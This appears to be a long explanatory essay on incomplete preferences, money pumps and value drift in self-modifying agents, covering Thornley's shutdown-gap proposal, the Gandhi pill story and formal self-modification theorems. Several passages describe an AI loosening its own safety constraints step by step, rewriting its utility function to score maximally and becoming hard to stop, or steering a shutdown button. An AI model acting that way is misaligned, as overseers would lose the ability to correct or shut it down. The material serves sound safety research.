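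In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield defends the habit as reasonable for agents who regard some options as incommensurate in value. He is replying to the philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, who claim that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Under the philosopher Elliott Thornley's less restrictive rule, the agent may cross gaps but may not settle on anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. An agent that moves from (10, 0) to (0, 7) must then refuse (5, 0), because both totals are lower there than at (10, 0), which it gave up. However long the chain gets, the first version will never prefer its starting point to the result.

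Thornley argues that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can work backwards from them. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces B and C. The rule could conflict with its preferences only if B were worse than A, so that the rule required C, and C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept A.

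The rule also defeats Gustafsson's four-offer pump. An agent that has turned down B won't take B⁻, and one that has turned down A⁻ won't take A⁻⁻. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to A or B, neither of which is worse than A⁻, so a cautious agent no longer has a reason to pay.

Gustafsson would call this attention to lost options a sunk-cost mistake. Thornley replies that the past only breaks ties. An agent with cyclic preferences that sticks to a plan to escape its money pump must at some point take B when it prefers A⁻, whereas an agent with gaps in its preferences only has to take B when it has no preference between the two. In related work, *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) uses incomplete preferences to help explain the sunk cost effect and status quo maintenance.

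If only tie-breaking is involved, Thornley's argument is stronger than Gustafsson's. Gustafsson's principle is plausible when an agent's preferences determine every choice, but here they leave the choice open, and the agent loses nothing it cares about by using the past to decide.

The rule is more fragile in an agent that modifies itself. The version at (0, 7) refuses (5, 0) only if it knows about (10, 0) and still follows the rule. A self-modification could remove the rule or the record of (10, 0), and the agent could then accept (5, 0) even though its preferences hadn't changed.

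Looking back doesn't stop the sweetening pump, so Thornley also has a fuller rule. He calls it Caprice, after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. The agent rules out any series of trades if another available series ends in something it prefers, and picks arbitrarily from the rest. If it knows that B leads to A⁺, it won't choose A.

The decision theorist Sami Petersen worked out a formal rule for choosing between whole plans. At each point, the agent lists the plans still open to it and drops any that it likes less than another, along with any it ranks equal to a dropped one. If several are left, it drops those that were unacceptable at an earlier point when another of them was acceptable. At the second offer in the souring pump, the plans ending in B and A⁻ both pass the first test. But at the start, A⁻ was unacceptable because the agent preferred A, while B was acceptable,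 so the agent keeps B.

Petersen's rule protects even a naive agent. Without the tie-break, such an agent can plan to end with B, accept the first trade, then plan again and take A⁻. Petersen proves that with the tie-break, it never ends with a plan that it likes less than another it could have followed. The proof covers decision trees the agent knows in full. It extends to chance events if their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, a restriction that isn't needed for a sophisticated agent. So a naive agent can avoid these losses without learning to predict itself, as long as it remembers how its plans compared. But Petersen assumes that the agent ranks plans the same way throughout. His result therefore applies to the agent that values knowledge and friendship, whose versions all share one rule, but not to Hammond's potential addict, whose first dose changes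 his ranking.

### Would the agent close its gaps?

Instead of following a rule, an agent that can modify itself could avoid the loss by completing its preferences. In the example, it could settle on equal weights, which give (10, 0) a total of 5 and (0, 7) a total of 3.5. It would then refuse the first step.

In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to do something like this. They treat such an agent as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and a veto, much like the weightings u and v. In their example, the members are John and David, who are sharing a pizza. Both like sausage best and cheese least. In between, John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They receive a few random offers to replace their current pizza, and they accept only if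 both prefer the new one.

The pair therefore prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, so they can never go from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which John gives up the first veto and David the second. This may be a bad deal for David if offers of pepperoni are much more common than offers of anchovy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy and receive at most one offer. If they start with mushroom, they have a 10% chance of being offered anchovy, and if they start with anchovy, they have a 40% chance of being offered pepperoni. Without any vetoes, trades from mushroom to anchovy raise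 their chance of ending with anchovy by 5 percentage points, while trades from anchovy to pepperoni lower it by 20.

Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise the contract. If David gives up his veto with a probability of only one quarter, anchovy loses 5 percentage points instead of 20. This matches its gain, so the chance of anchovy stays at 50%, while mushroom falls from 50% to 45% and pepperoni rises from zero to 5%. Both men prefer this shift from mushroom to pepperoni.

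The trick applies whenever an agent prefers one option to another but can't rank either against a third. Both money pumps rely on this pattern. Without it, any options the agent can't rank behave like ties, so Wentworth and Lorell can sort all the options into levels and number the levels to get a utility function. They conclude that an agent whose preferences contain this pattern keeps having a reason to change them until it maximises utility.

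Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument that still needs rigorous work. It assumes that the members agree about which offers are likely, that they can reach a bargain, and that the contract binds them. It also assumes that the members are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell think this odd combination does occur, for instance when a designer, evolution or a training process shapes an agent that will later choose myopically.

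Thornley replies that the argument shows only that one decision rule is bad. John and David accept a trade only if both strictly prefer the result, which is Wentworth's own earlier rule. Under the Caprice rule, a pair who knew that anchovy would lead to pepperoni would accept the anchovy, so they would gain nothing from the contract.

And if they didn't know, he continues, missing the pepperoni would give them no reason to change their preferences. Someone who fails to buy a winning lottery ticket hasn't learned that anything is wrong with what she wants. If the designer is far-sighted but the agent is short-sighted, the benefit depends on which offers are likely. Suppose half of the agent's trees let it get A⁺ by first taking B, and half let it get B⁺ by first taking A. If it chooses A with probability p, it misses out with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is.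 If instead 60% of the trees require taking B first, making the agent always choose B lowers that probability to 40%. To lower it further, the designer has to make the agent far-sighted, and then the agent can use Caprice.

Wentworth answers that the difficulty is that even a far-sighted agent may not know what trades it will be offered. He suspects that this is hard to see in small decision trees because they give most trades a probability of zero. He also notices that completing its preferences never leaves the agent worse off in Thornley's counterexamples.

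Thornley largely accepts the last point, though it is awkward for him. Agents usually have a reason to keep their preferences, because a successor that wanted something else would choose things they don't want. But if an agent has a gap between x and y and comes to prefer x, its successor will choose x, and the agent has no objection to that. So it has no reason here to protect the gap. Thornley mentions Tim L. Williamson's counterargument that closing one gap will often lead to choices between other options that look bad from the agent's present point of view, but a brief version of it didn't convince him.

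In the knowledge and friendship example, the agent can safely complete its preferences by settling on any weight for knowledge between 0.4 and 0.6. Its successor will then never choose something the agent now likes less, because any option that ranks higher under both 0.4 and 0.6 also ranks higher under every weight between them. If the agent settles on 0.3, its successor will trade (10, 0) for (0, 5), which is a loss under both of the agent's present weightings.

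### Is completing better in every state of the world?

Thornley's replies are weakest when the agent is unsure what it will be offered. Suppose it holds A and can swap it for B. If it does, there is an even chance that it can then swap B for A⁺. A participant in the debate argued that keeping A is a mistake, because an agent that takes B, and then A⁺ if it can, ends up with something better than A half the time and something no worse the other half.

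Thornley distinguishes two relations between gambles. One gamble statewise dominates another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some. It merely pseudodominates if it is better in some states and, in the others, either at least as good or separated by a gap. Taking B only pseudodominates keeping A, since there is a gap whenever the second offer fails to come. An agent that always preferred the pseudodominating gamble would have cyclic preferences, as a single coin toss shows:

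- B for certain pseudodominates a gamble on B⁻ if heads and A⁺ if tails, because B is better than B⁻.
- That gamble pseudodominates A for certain, because A⁺ is better than A.
- A for certain pseudodominates a gamble on A⁻ if heads and B⁺ if tails, because A is better than A⁻.
- That gamble pseudodominates B for certain, because B⁺ is better than B.

The principle that would lead the agent to complete its preferences would thus first make them cyclic. This seems to be a decisive objection to the principle, though not to every argument for completing preferences.

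The same participant then used the randomising trick. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin whenever it meets a gap in its preferences. It ends with A half the time, B three eighths of the time and A⁺ one eighth of the time. It could instead keep A only a quarter of the time, and otherwise take B and always accept A⁺ when the offer comes. It would then end with A a quarter of the time, and with B and A⁺ three eighths of the time each. The chance of B is unchanged, and a quarter of the probability has moved from A to A⁺. The agent could get this improvement by completing its preferences at random, so a dealer might even charge it for the chance to do so.

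This argument works against an agent that settles each gap in its preferences separately as it comes up, but an agent that ranks whole plans before it starts, including plans with random steps, would never pick the inferior plan. The participant withdrew the argument after concluding that Thornley's rule amounts to choosing a policy at the start and carrying it out, which would leave self-modification nothing to improve. So an agent with gaps doesn't need to complete its preferences, but it does have to coordinate its arbitrary choices.

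It is unsettled how such an agent should rank gambles. The usual method, which *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* calls the dominant tradition, uses a set of utility functions and compares gambles by their expected values under each. For a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), both expected totals are 5, so the agent prefers the toss to (4.5, 4.5) for certain. It does so even though it has a preferential gap between (4.5, 4.5) and each possible result of the toss.

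The axiom of Negative Dominance forbids this. The paper proves that, if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, Negative Dominance is incompatible with Independence, the axiom that an agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer a gamble on X to the same gamble with Y in its place. Wentworth and Lorell's contract replaces some mushroom with pepperoni and leaves the rest of the gamble unchanged, so by Independence John and David should prefer the result. If they gave up Independence to keep Negative Dominance, they would need another reason to sign.

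### Trammelling

An agent that never decides to close its gaps might still close them in practice, by honouring its past choices. Suppose it picks B over A and then, unexpectedly, can swap B for A⁻. It has a gap between these two, but it has already given up A, which is better than A⁻, so it must keep B. Someone who saw only this choice would say that it prefers B to A⁻. Petersen calls this trammelling. The worry is that, after enough choices, the agent will behave as if its preferences were complete.

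This matters for AI because Thornley wants to use preference gaps to keep AI systems under control. His proposed agent has a gap between any two futures in which it is shut down at different times. He hopes it would pursue its goals within each kind of future but wouldn't give anything up to prevent or hasten its shutdown. The proposal would fail if the agent's own choices closed these gaps.

Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't occur when the agent knows its decision tree. For example, suppose a mule that can't rank hay against water sets off towards the hay. Its next steps are now predictable, but water was just as acceptable when it chose. Petersen also proves that the agent's arbitrary choices remain arbitrary if the tree grows in ways the agent never considered but contains no new outcomes. If new outcomes appear, some trammelling can occur, but he proves a limit to it. If the outcomes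 fall into classes, such that the agent can rank any two in the same class but no two in different classes, it will still choose arbitrarily among at least as many outcomes as there are classes, however many choices it makes.

That limit applies only if the outcomes fall into such classes. Futures with different shutdown times do in a simplified version of Thornley's proposal, because no improvement to one makes the agent prefer it to another. The outcomes in the versions that value knowledge and friendship don't, because the agent can rank (10, 0) against (0, 4), and (0, 4) against (0, 7), but not (10, 0) against (0, 7). Kay's gap is probably of this kind too, since Kay would presumably prefer a long enough holiday. Petersen's more general result covers such cases, but it protects a choice only among options that have gaps between them and that no other outcome beats.

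The two sides also disagree about what would count as complete preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences might take either A⁺ or B when offered A, A⁺ and B, and either A⁺ or B⁺ when offered A⁺, B and B⁺. No complete ranking predicts both patterns, because an agent indifferent between A⁺ and B would have to prefer B⁺ to A⁺, and so would never take A⁺ when B⁺ was available. Petersen takes this to show that the agent's preferences really are incomplete. His critics reply that an agent with complete preferences could have produced any single series of choices, and that a deployed AI system makes only one such series.

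Wentworth argues that an agent that picks a plan at the start and follows it may pick one in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then work to keep it unpressed. He thinks Petersen has only moved the trammelling to the first moment. Petersen answers that his rule was never meant to secure shutdown by itself. The rule keeps several plans acceptable, so the agent has no preference about shifting probability between them, and Thornley's other conditions must govern what the agent then does.

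Another critic uses the sweetening pump to pose a dilemma. Let A and the better A⁺ be futures in which the button stays unpressed, and B one in which someone presses it. An agent that won't go from A through B to reach A⁺ gives up a sure gain, but one that will is deliberately trading A for B, though it prefers neither, and so acts to influence the button. Petersen replies that A⁺ and B are both acceptable endings, so the agent has no reason to shift probability from one to the other. This reply seems incomplete, because the critic's objection concerns the first step, from A to B. Wentworth says the question is whether the agent will refuse to spend resources on changing the button's state while still spending them on improvements within each state. Petersen said he couldn't give a definite answer until he had combined his rule with the rest of Thornley's conditions, which he hadn't yet done.

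## How can every step be accepted and the whole chain be rejected?

Petersen's rule doesn't protect a naive agent whose self-modifications change how it ranks its plans. Such an agent can reach an outcome that its original version would reject, even though no version regrets its own choice. The best-known illustration is a story about Mahatma Gandhi by the blogger Scott Alexander.

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows that they would. He is then offered a million dollars to take a pill that would make him 1% less reluctant to murder. With 99% of his reluctance left, he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity. He accepts, and then gets the same offer again.

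Alexander supposes that the original Gandhi would take five pills and stop at 95%, the lowest level at which he could be sure of remaining a pacifist in practice. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has already taken five. He cares a little less about pacifism, and 90% seems acceptable to him. If each Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to 5 points more murderous, he goes from 95% to 90%, then to 85%, and after twenty rounds he has no reluctance to kill.

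### A yardstick that moves with the version

Each Gandhi tolerates a small departure from his current self, but this tolerance is not transitive. The original Gandhi tolerates the Gandhi at 95%, who tolerates the Gandhi at 90%, yet the original doesn't tolerate the Gandhi at 90%.

This doesn't give any version of Gandhi cyclic preferences. Each version can rank every level of reluctance, together with the money that comes with it, from best to worst. Transitivity fails only for a relation between different versions. Quinn's self-torturer also moves by small steps, but the conflict is within one man's preferences.

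Alexander concludes from the story that real slippery slopes resemble Gandhi's if changing the rules also changes our opinion about how the rules should change. He thinks the Catholic Church may reason this way about its traditions, fearing that if it gives one up, people will respect tradition less and want to give up more. A pill that damaged Gandhi's health but not his values would be different, because he would stop once the damage outweighed the money.

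Time can have the same effect as the pill. Alexander describes playing a computer game at midnight when he has work in the morning. He values the next ten minutes highly and doesn't much mind whether he goes to bed at 12:10 or 12:20, so he plays for ten more. At 12:10 he makes the same decision, and he is still playing at sunrise. Alexander calls this much the same process, but nothing brings the last Gandhi back to the first one's opinion, whereas the player expects to be miserable the next day and will then agree with his earlier self that he should have stopped.

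### How drift differs from a money pump

In a money pump, the agent's preferences can stay the same throughout. Gustafsson's recruit still ranks the contracts as he did at the start, so after the third swap he can tell that he is worse off. Gandhi, by contrast, ends up with $100 million and values he may be quite happy with. Asking the agent afterwards whether it has lost anything can therefore expose a money pump but may not expose value drift.

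The two cases also differ in who gets paid. A dealer who runs a money pump profits from every round and needs no other motive, but whoever buys Gandhi's pacifism has to pay him, and so must want something from the change. No buyer is needed if the change itself rewards the agent. A program that makes decisions faster each time it relaxes a safety check is in Gandhi's position even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

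The scholar who became a merchant and then a politician falls between the two cases. His preferences changed at each step, as Gandhi's do, but he eventually returned to his original preferences and could see what he had lost. An agent whose values drift may never return to preferences that would make it object to the changes.

### A hundred pills

The story leaves the size of Gandhi's tolerance vague. An invented model, which comes from none of the writers discussed here, makes the steps exact. Number the versions by how many pills they have taken, from V₀ to V₁₀₀. Each version values taking d more pills, in millions of dollars, at

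d − d²/10.

The first term is the payment. The second measures how bad it would be, by that version's own values, to become d points less reluctant to murder. Every version uses the same formula and measures d from its own current reluctance.

Under V₀, one pill is worth 0.9 and five are worth 2.5, the maximum. A sixth pill would lower the total by 0.1, ten pills are worth 0, and all one hundred are worth −900.

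A naive V₀ plans to take five pills and takes the first. V₁ then plans again and also finds that five more pills would be best, so it plans to stop at six. V₂ plans to stop at seven. The stopping point stays five pills away, and the agent never stops while the offers continue. Like Strotz's spendthrift, it never completes a plan. Alexander's Gandhi finishes each block of five before he reconsiders, but he also keeps taking pills as long as they are offered.

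A myopic agent doesn't plan to stop. It compares taking one pill with taking none and values the pill at 0.9. After taking it, the agent makes the same comparison and gets 0.9 again. The two agents behave alike here because the first step is beneficial by itself, unlike joining the gym.

*Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking* (2019) draws on an essay by Clayton Christensen to describe a similar mistake in ordinary life. A parent who stops work each day to collect the children is sometimes in the middle of something, and missing one evening with them does little harm. Christensen objects that this calculation is short-sighted because it leaves out what each evening contributes to a family habit of eating together. He thinks the mistake is most serious in moral matters, since cheating once weakens a person's resolve not to cheat again. The moral case is the closest to Gandhi's, because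 cheating changes the person who will make the next decision.

In the model, it is also much cheaper to buy the change in small steps. V₀ would want at least $1,000 million to take all hundred pills at once, since 100²/10 is 1,000. But every version will take a single pill for anything over $100,000, so a buyer could get the same result one pill at a time for slightly more than $10 million. The total price approaches zero as the steps get smaller. If each pill were half as strong, for example, the buyer would need two hundred of them but would pay only about $5 million in total.

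### What the model depends on

This result depends on small departures causing disproportionately small losses. Suppose instead that each pill caused the same loss however many the agent took. If that loss were below $1 million, V₀ would accept the first pill and all hundred. If it were above $1 million, V₀ would refuse the first. Either way, V₀ would not accept the first step and reject the whole chain.

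For V₀ to reject the whole chain, the point from which each version measures must also move far enough from V₀'s position. If every version measured from V₀'s position, the agent would take five pills and stop. If each version measures from a point halfway between V₀'s position and its own, the agent stops after nine or ten pills, which V₀ considers no worse than taking none. If the point is four fifths of the way to the version's own position, the agent stops after 23 pills, which V₀ values at −29.9. So the agent can go further than V₀ would accept even when each version still measures partly from V₀'s position.

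The offers must also continue. If they stop after five pills, the naive agent completes the plan that is best under V₀ by accident. If they stop after eight, the agent has gone past that plan, but the outcome is still worth 1.6 under V₀, which is better than refusing every pill. Refusing every pill is better under V₀ only if the chain is longer than ten pills.

The chain also depends on every version tolerating as much change as the one before. Alexander supposes this, but it could be false. If the original Gandhi tolerated a fall of 5 points, the next a fall of 2.5, the next 1.25 and so on, his reluctance would never drop to 90%. So a self-modification that makes an agent more cautious about further changes can limit value drift.

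Finally, no version may give weight to V₀'s plan. A version can forget the plan, or remember it and disregard it. The Gandhi at 95% remembers the original and thinks of him as "that stuck-up goody-goody". The rules that protected agents with preference gaps don't help here, because they use the past only to break ties, and V₅ strictly prefers a sixth pill. A resolute agent would stop at five. Alexander's remedy is for the first Gandhi to bind the later ones to his limit.

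### Which versions reject the end?

In the model, at least one earlier version of the agent would endorse where the chain ends. Whether a version would do so depends partly on whether it compares the end with stopping where it is now or with never having started.

The formula so far covers only further pills, so the second comparison needs one more assumption. Suppose a version dislikes being less pacifist than it is now as much as it dislikes being more pacifist. Version Vₖ then values ending up at m pills, with the m million dollars, at m − (m − k)²/10. This gives the following values for the end of the chain, in millions of dollars.

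| Version judging | The end compared with stopping now | The end compared with never starting |
|---|---|---|
| V₀ | −900 | −900 |
| V₄₅ | −247.5 | 0 |
| V₅₀ | −200 | +100 |
| V₉₀ | 0 | +900 |
| V₉₅ | +2.5 | +1,000 |
| V₁₀₀ | 0 | +1,100 |

V₀ to V₈₉ would all rather stop where they are than go on to the end. V₉₀ is indifferent, and the nine versions after it prefer the end. Indifference counts as endorsement, so ten of the hundred earlier versions endorse the end.

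Versions V₀ to V₄₄ would also rather never have started, while those from V₄₆ onwards prefer the end to the beginning. V₄₆ to V₈₉ therefore want to stop the chain but wouldn't undo it. A person halfway through such a series of preference changes could sincerely oppose both further change and a return to their original preferences.

V₁₀₀ approves of the outcome, and it would want more than $1,100 million to give up its winnings and become V₀ again. But this depends on the added assumption, because the mechanism requires only that each version accept the next pill. If the pills had left Gandhi with some admiration for the man he used to be, V₁₀₀ might have taken every pill and still regret the whole series.

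So the claim holds for every version more than ten pills from the end, including the first version in any chain longer than ten pills. It fails for the last few versions, which differ so little from the final one that they would judge the remaining change worth making.

### Would an AI allow its values to drift?

*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018) applies Alexander's story to an AI that improves itself. It defines a Schelling shift as a failure to anticipate that changing a parameter will make the next version more willing to change it further. In the main example, the parameter is how strictly the AI follows a constraint. The first version is sure that it will still behave perfectly at 95% of the original strictness, so it relaxes the constraint that far to perform better. The second version reasons the same way and lowers the strictness to 95% of that, or 90.25% of the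 original. Unlike Alexander's Gandhi, this AI never reaches zero, because each step removes only 5% of the remaining strictness, but it falls below half the original strictness after fourteen steps.

The author gives several reasons why an AI might not foresee this. It would have to know how each parameter affects its willingness to change that parameter, including in a successor more intelligent than itself. The shift might also come ten modifications later rather than with the next one. In the meantime, an observer might see nothing wrong. For example, an AI that wants people to be well might give slightly more weight to brain chemistry and slightly less to purpose and meaning, and continue in that direction. Its behaviour would look fine until a much more capable version could drug the whole population into permanent euphoria.

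A commenter objected that almost any AI would want to avoid value drift, so people needn't solve the problem for it. The commenter made an exception for an AI that starts well below human intelligence and improves by modifying itself. The author agreed that an AI would have this incentive but thought that one of roughly human intelligence might still wrongly believe a marginal change was safe.

For naive agents, the author's argument is stronger than the commenter's. An agent with values V₀ strongly wants to avoid the end of the chain, which it rates at −900, but it takes the first pill because it expects to stop at five. Its mistake is in forecasting its own choices, not in its motives. The commenter's objection is stronger against an AI that can predict its successors' choices, though such an AI is no longer choosing naively. Another commenter doubted that all drift is a mistake, since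 values may change to become consistent with one another.

### Armstrong's seven versions

Gandhi gives up something he values in return for money. In *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes an agent that drifts by trying to become a better person. His target is a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a very powerful AI should act on our coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which is roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished to be. Armstrong imagines where this might take him:

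1. Armstrong 1 wants to value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 sees no good reason to favour humans over animals, so he extends equal concern to all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 finds the boundary of sentience arbitrary and extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 finds the boundary of life unclear, with viruses as an example, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
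6. Armstrong 6 decides that there is beauty in everything, so he makes himself value everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

As with Gandhi, the standard for judging each step changes along the way. Whether a boundary looks arbitrary depends on what the person already cares about, and each Armstrong removes a boundary that his predecessor had left in place. But Armstrong's steps are moral arguments that nobody pays him to accept. Each Armstrong wants the next change, whereas Gandhi merely tolerates his.

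Armstrong says that the person he hopes to become may well act rightly and still be wrong about whom to become next. He doesn't think Armstrong 1 owes Armstrong 7 respect merely because Armstrong 7's values grew out of his own. Torture could probably make him accept any values, and that wouldn't be a reason to honour them. He imagines someone objecting that this case is different because he would become Armstrong 7 by following a path he wanted to follow. Armstrong treats this as a warning and says he must change the path now that he knows where it leads. He isn't sure what to give up, since becoming more altruistic and learning more both still sound good to him.

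Several readers objected to individual steps. One pointed out that deciding to value all worthwhile things is circular, and argued that a more intelligent Armstrong should be better at noticing such errors. Another replied that a blurred boundary doesn't make everything on either side of it equal, so Armstrong 4 could care about living things in different degrees. These are good objections to this particular chain, but they weaken Armstrong's conclusion less, because he claims only that such drift is possible, and a chain of better arguments might lead just as far from the original values.

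It is also difficult to find the step to prohibit. One reader imagined showing the sequence to an AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks which transition was the first forbidden one and what general rule prohibits it. The person isn't clever enough to answer and asks for an upgrade, so the AI asks for a rule for which upgrades are safe.

Another reader thought that CEV already requires Armstrong 1 to approve Armstrong 2 before the process continues. In the pill model, this check wouldn't help, because V₀ is happy to become V₁. The first version would have to judge every later one too. That would stop the drift, but as a different reader noted, it would also prevent a committed racist's values from ever improving, so it matters whether some drift is moral growth.

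In a later post, *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong suggests that many AI safety problems have self-referential convergence criteria. The process that changes the agent also shapes the test for whether the process has reached a good result. His examples include AIs that create dangerously different successors, and reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together.

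### Accepted updates under a fixed standard

An agent can also accept every step of a bad chain even if its standards never change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for programs that must pass an automatic test before they replace their predecessors. The test counts how many tasks a program solves within a time limit, while the true score counts every task it eventually solves.

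With six tasks, the first program in the construction solves all of them too slowly, so it scores 0 on the test and has a true score of 6. The next program solves one task quickly and four slowly, and fails the last, which raises the test score to 1 and lowers the true score to 5. After two more updates of this kind, the program solves three tasks quickly and fails the other three. Every update was accepted because it raised the test score, but the true score fell from 6 to 3.

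Here the measurement is at fault. Running the test again with a longer time limit reveals the loss. In the pill model, each version already knows exactly what the next pill does, so a more thorough test wouldn't change its choice. The standard here is also fixed, since every program in the chain gets the same score whoever runs the test. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) keeps the standard fixed too in its main setting. Each update changes the agent that will propose the next one, but the theory scores every agent on the same distribution of users' tasks.

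In experiments with language models, the current version often judges its successor, so the standard could change from one version to the next. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt and could test a new draft, adopt it or declare itself finished. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached its 101st version without declaring itself finished.

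That apparent chain of accepted steps is weak evidence of drift. For a sample of rewrites, Stroganov had the model answer the same question under the old prompt and the new one. The model, running under the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which was which. In all twenty comparisons for GPT-4o, its choice changed with the order of the answers, so it had no reliable preference. The prompts also kept mentioning the same core values. But the answer comparisons covered only neighbouring versions, and the pill model shows why that isn't enough to rule out drift. Twenty steps too small to notice could add up to a large difference between the first prompt and the last.

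The same check found a different problem in GPT-5.1. Under its old prompt, the model preferred the old answer in eight comparisons and the new one in three, and was undecided in seven. Many of the rewrites GPT-5.1 adopted therefore failed by the standard of the version that adopted them. Unlike value drift, in which every step passes by that standard, this is a misjudgement of single steps.

GPT-4o moved further when Stroganov asked it to make itself happier. In one run, its early prompts included a statement that, as an AI, it didn't experience emotions as humans do. The tenth version no longer mentioned AI, and the twentieth described finding "deep joy" in existence. Under the same instruction, Google's Gemini-3 Pro called itself the Weaver, then rejected that identity for the Gardener. It returned to earlier identities every four or five versions, much as the politician went back to being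 a scholar. Stroganov didn't ask the first version in either run to judge the last, so neither run shows that the first version would reject the last.

When agents can edit their values while working on a task, the task may make them more alike. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) compared coding agents under six starting conditions. The gap between the highest and lowest average final scores was three times as wide when the values were fixed as when the agents could revise them. Scores can converge while values stay different, but in a preliminary reading, the revised values had become longer and more specific to the task.

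Reversing an edit may not restore the earlier version. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), two language models answered questions after an edit to their descriptions of themselves, and again after the experimenters had reversed it. Their answers after the reversal were still almost as far from their original answers as before it. The models may have carried the change forward in memories they had built up under the edited description, though the experimenters warn that the result could also come from how they measured the distance.

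## What has been proved about agents that can rewrite themselves?

The stories of Gandhi's pills and Armstrong's seven selves show how an agent's preferences might drift through a series of changes it accepts, but they don't establish which kinds of agent are at risk. AI theorists have studied this question using mathematical models in which an agent can choose to rewrite itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves the central results. It compares three kinds of agent, one of which is a naive agent under another name.

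### Actions that choose a successor

In the model, the agent acts at each time step and then receives a percept, which is whatever it observes next. Its policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of actions and percepts. One part of each action affects the world, as a chess move does, and the other part picks the policy that will choose the next action. An agent can stay as it is by picking the policy it already has.

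In a second form of the model, the agent instead picks its next utility function, which gives each step a score from 0 to 1. The next version of the agent then acts to maximise that function. When the agent adds up future scores, it multiplies each one by a constant γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it must wait. The maximum total, reached when every step scores 1, is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, the maximum is 10.

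If an agent can rewrite itself, its actions include choosing a new policy, which is itself a rule for choosing actions. There are always more policies than actions, so the actions can't include every policy. The agent therefore chooses from a set of names for policies, such as the set of all computer programs, and some policies have no name.

Everitt and colleagues let the agent pick any named policy at any time, alongside any action in the world. They also assume modification independence, which means that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about what it will observe depend on how it has changed itself. A self-modification therefore matters only through what later versions of the agent do.

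### Whose values, and whose choices?

An agent that can rewrite itself needs a way to value futures in which it is different. It must settle whether to evaluate those futures with its current or future utility function, and whether to predict its actions in them from its current or future policy.

A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent scores all future steps by its current utility function and expects its current policy to make every later choice, whatever successor it picks. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it expects each successor to follow the successor's own policy.

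In symbols, let h be the history so far and h′ the history one step later. Let u be the agent's current utility function, and let u′ and π′ be the utility function and policy it picks for its successor. The values of following a policy π are then

hedonistic: H(π, h) = E[u′(h′) + γ · H(π, h′)]

ignorant: I(π, h) = E[u(h′) + γ · I(π, h′)]

realistic: R(π, h) = E[u(h′) + γ · R(π′, h′)]

where E is an average over the possible percepts, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. The ignorant and realistic formulas differ only in the policy that acts from the next step on.

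The ignorant agent is the formal counterpart of the naive chooser, and the realistic agent is that of the sophisticated chooser. The hedonistic agent has no counterpart in the Ulysses example, where every kind of chooser judges by what he wants now.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it scores an average of 0.6 per move while it tries to win and 0.1 after it stops trying, and that γ is 0.9. In the formal model, the command accompanies an ordinary move, so typing it does not itself lower the score.

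| Agent | Whose utility function judges? | Whose policy does it expect to act? | Value of never changing | Value of the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future version's | Either | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The current version's | The current version's | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The current version's | The future version's | 6 | 1.5 |

The realistic agent counts 0.6 for the present move and 0.1 for each later one, for a total of 1.5. The original utility function would also give the other two agents 1.5 if they typed the command, whatever they expected.

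### The three theorems

Theorem 14 covers the hedonistic agent. Let π* be a policy that always picks the utility function that returns 1. Then for every policy π and every history h,

H(π, h) ≤ H(π*, h).

Under π*, every future step scores 1, so the total is 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. The hedonistic agent therefore has an incentive to change itself. After the change, every move in the world looks equally good to it. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its score and becomes hard to stop.

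The ignorant agent has no such reason. Theorem 15 compares two policies, π and σ, that are identical except that after history h they pick different successors. If the policies themselves ignore past modifications,

I(π, h) = I(σ, h).

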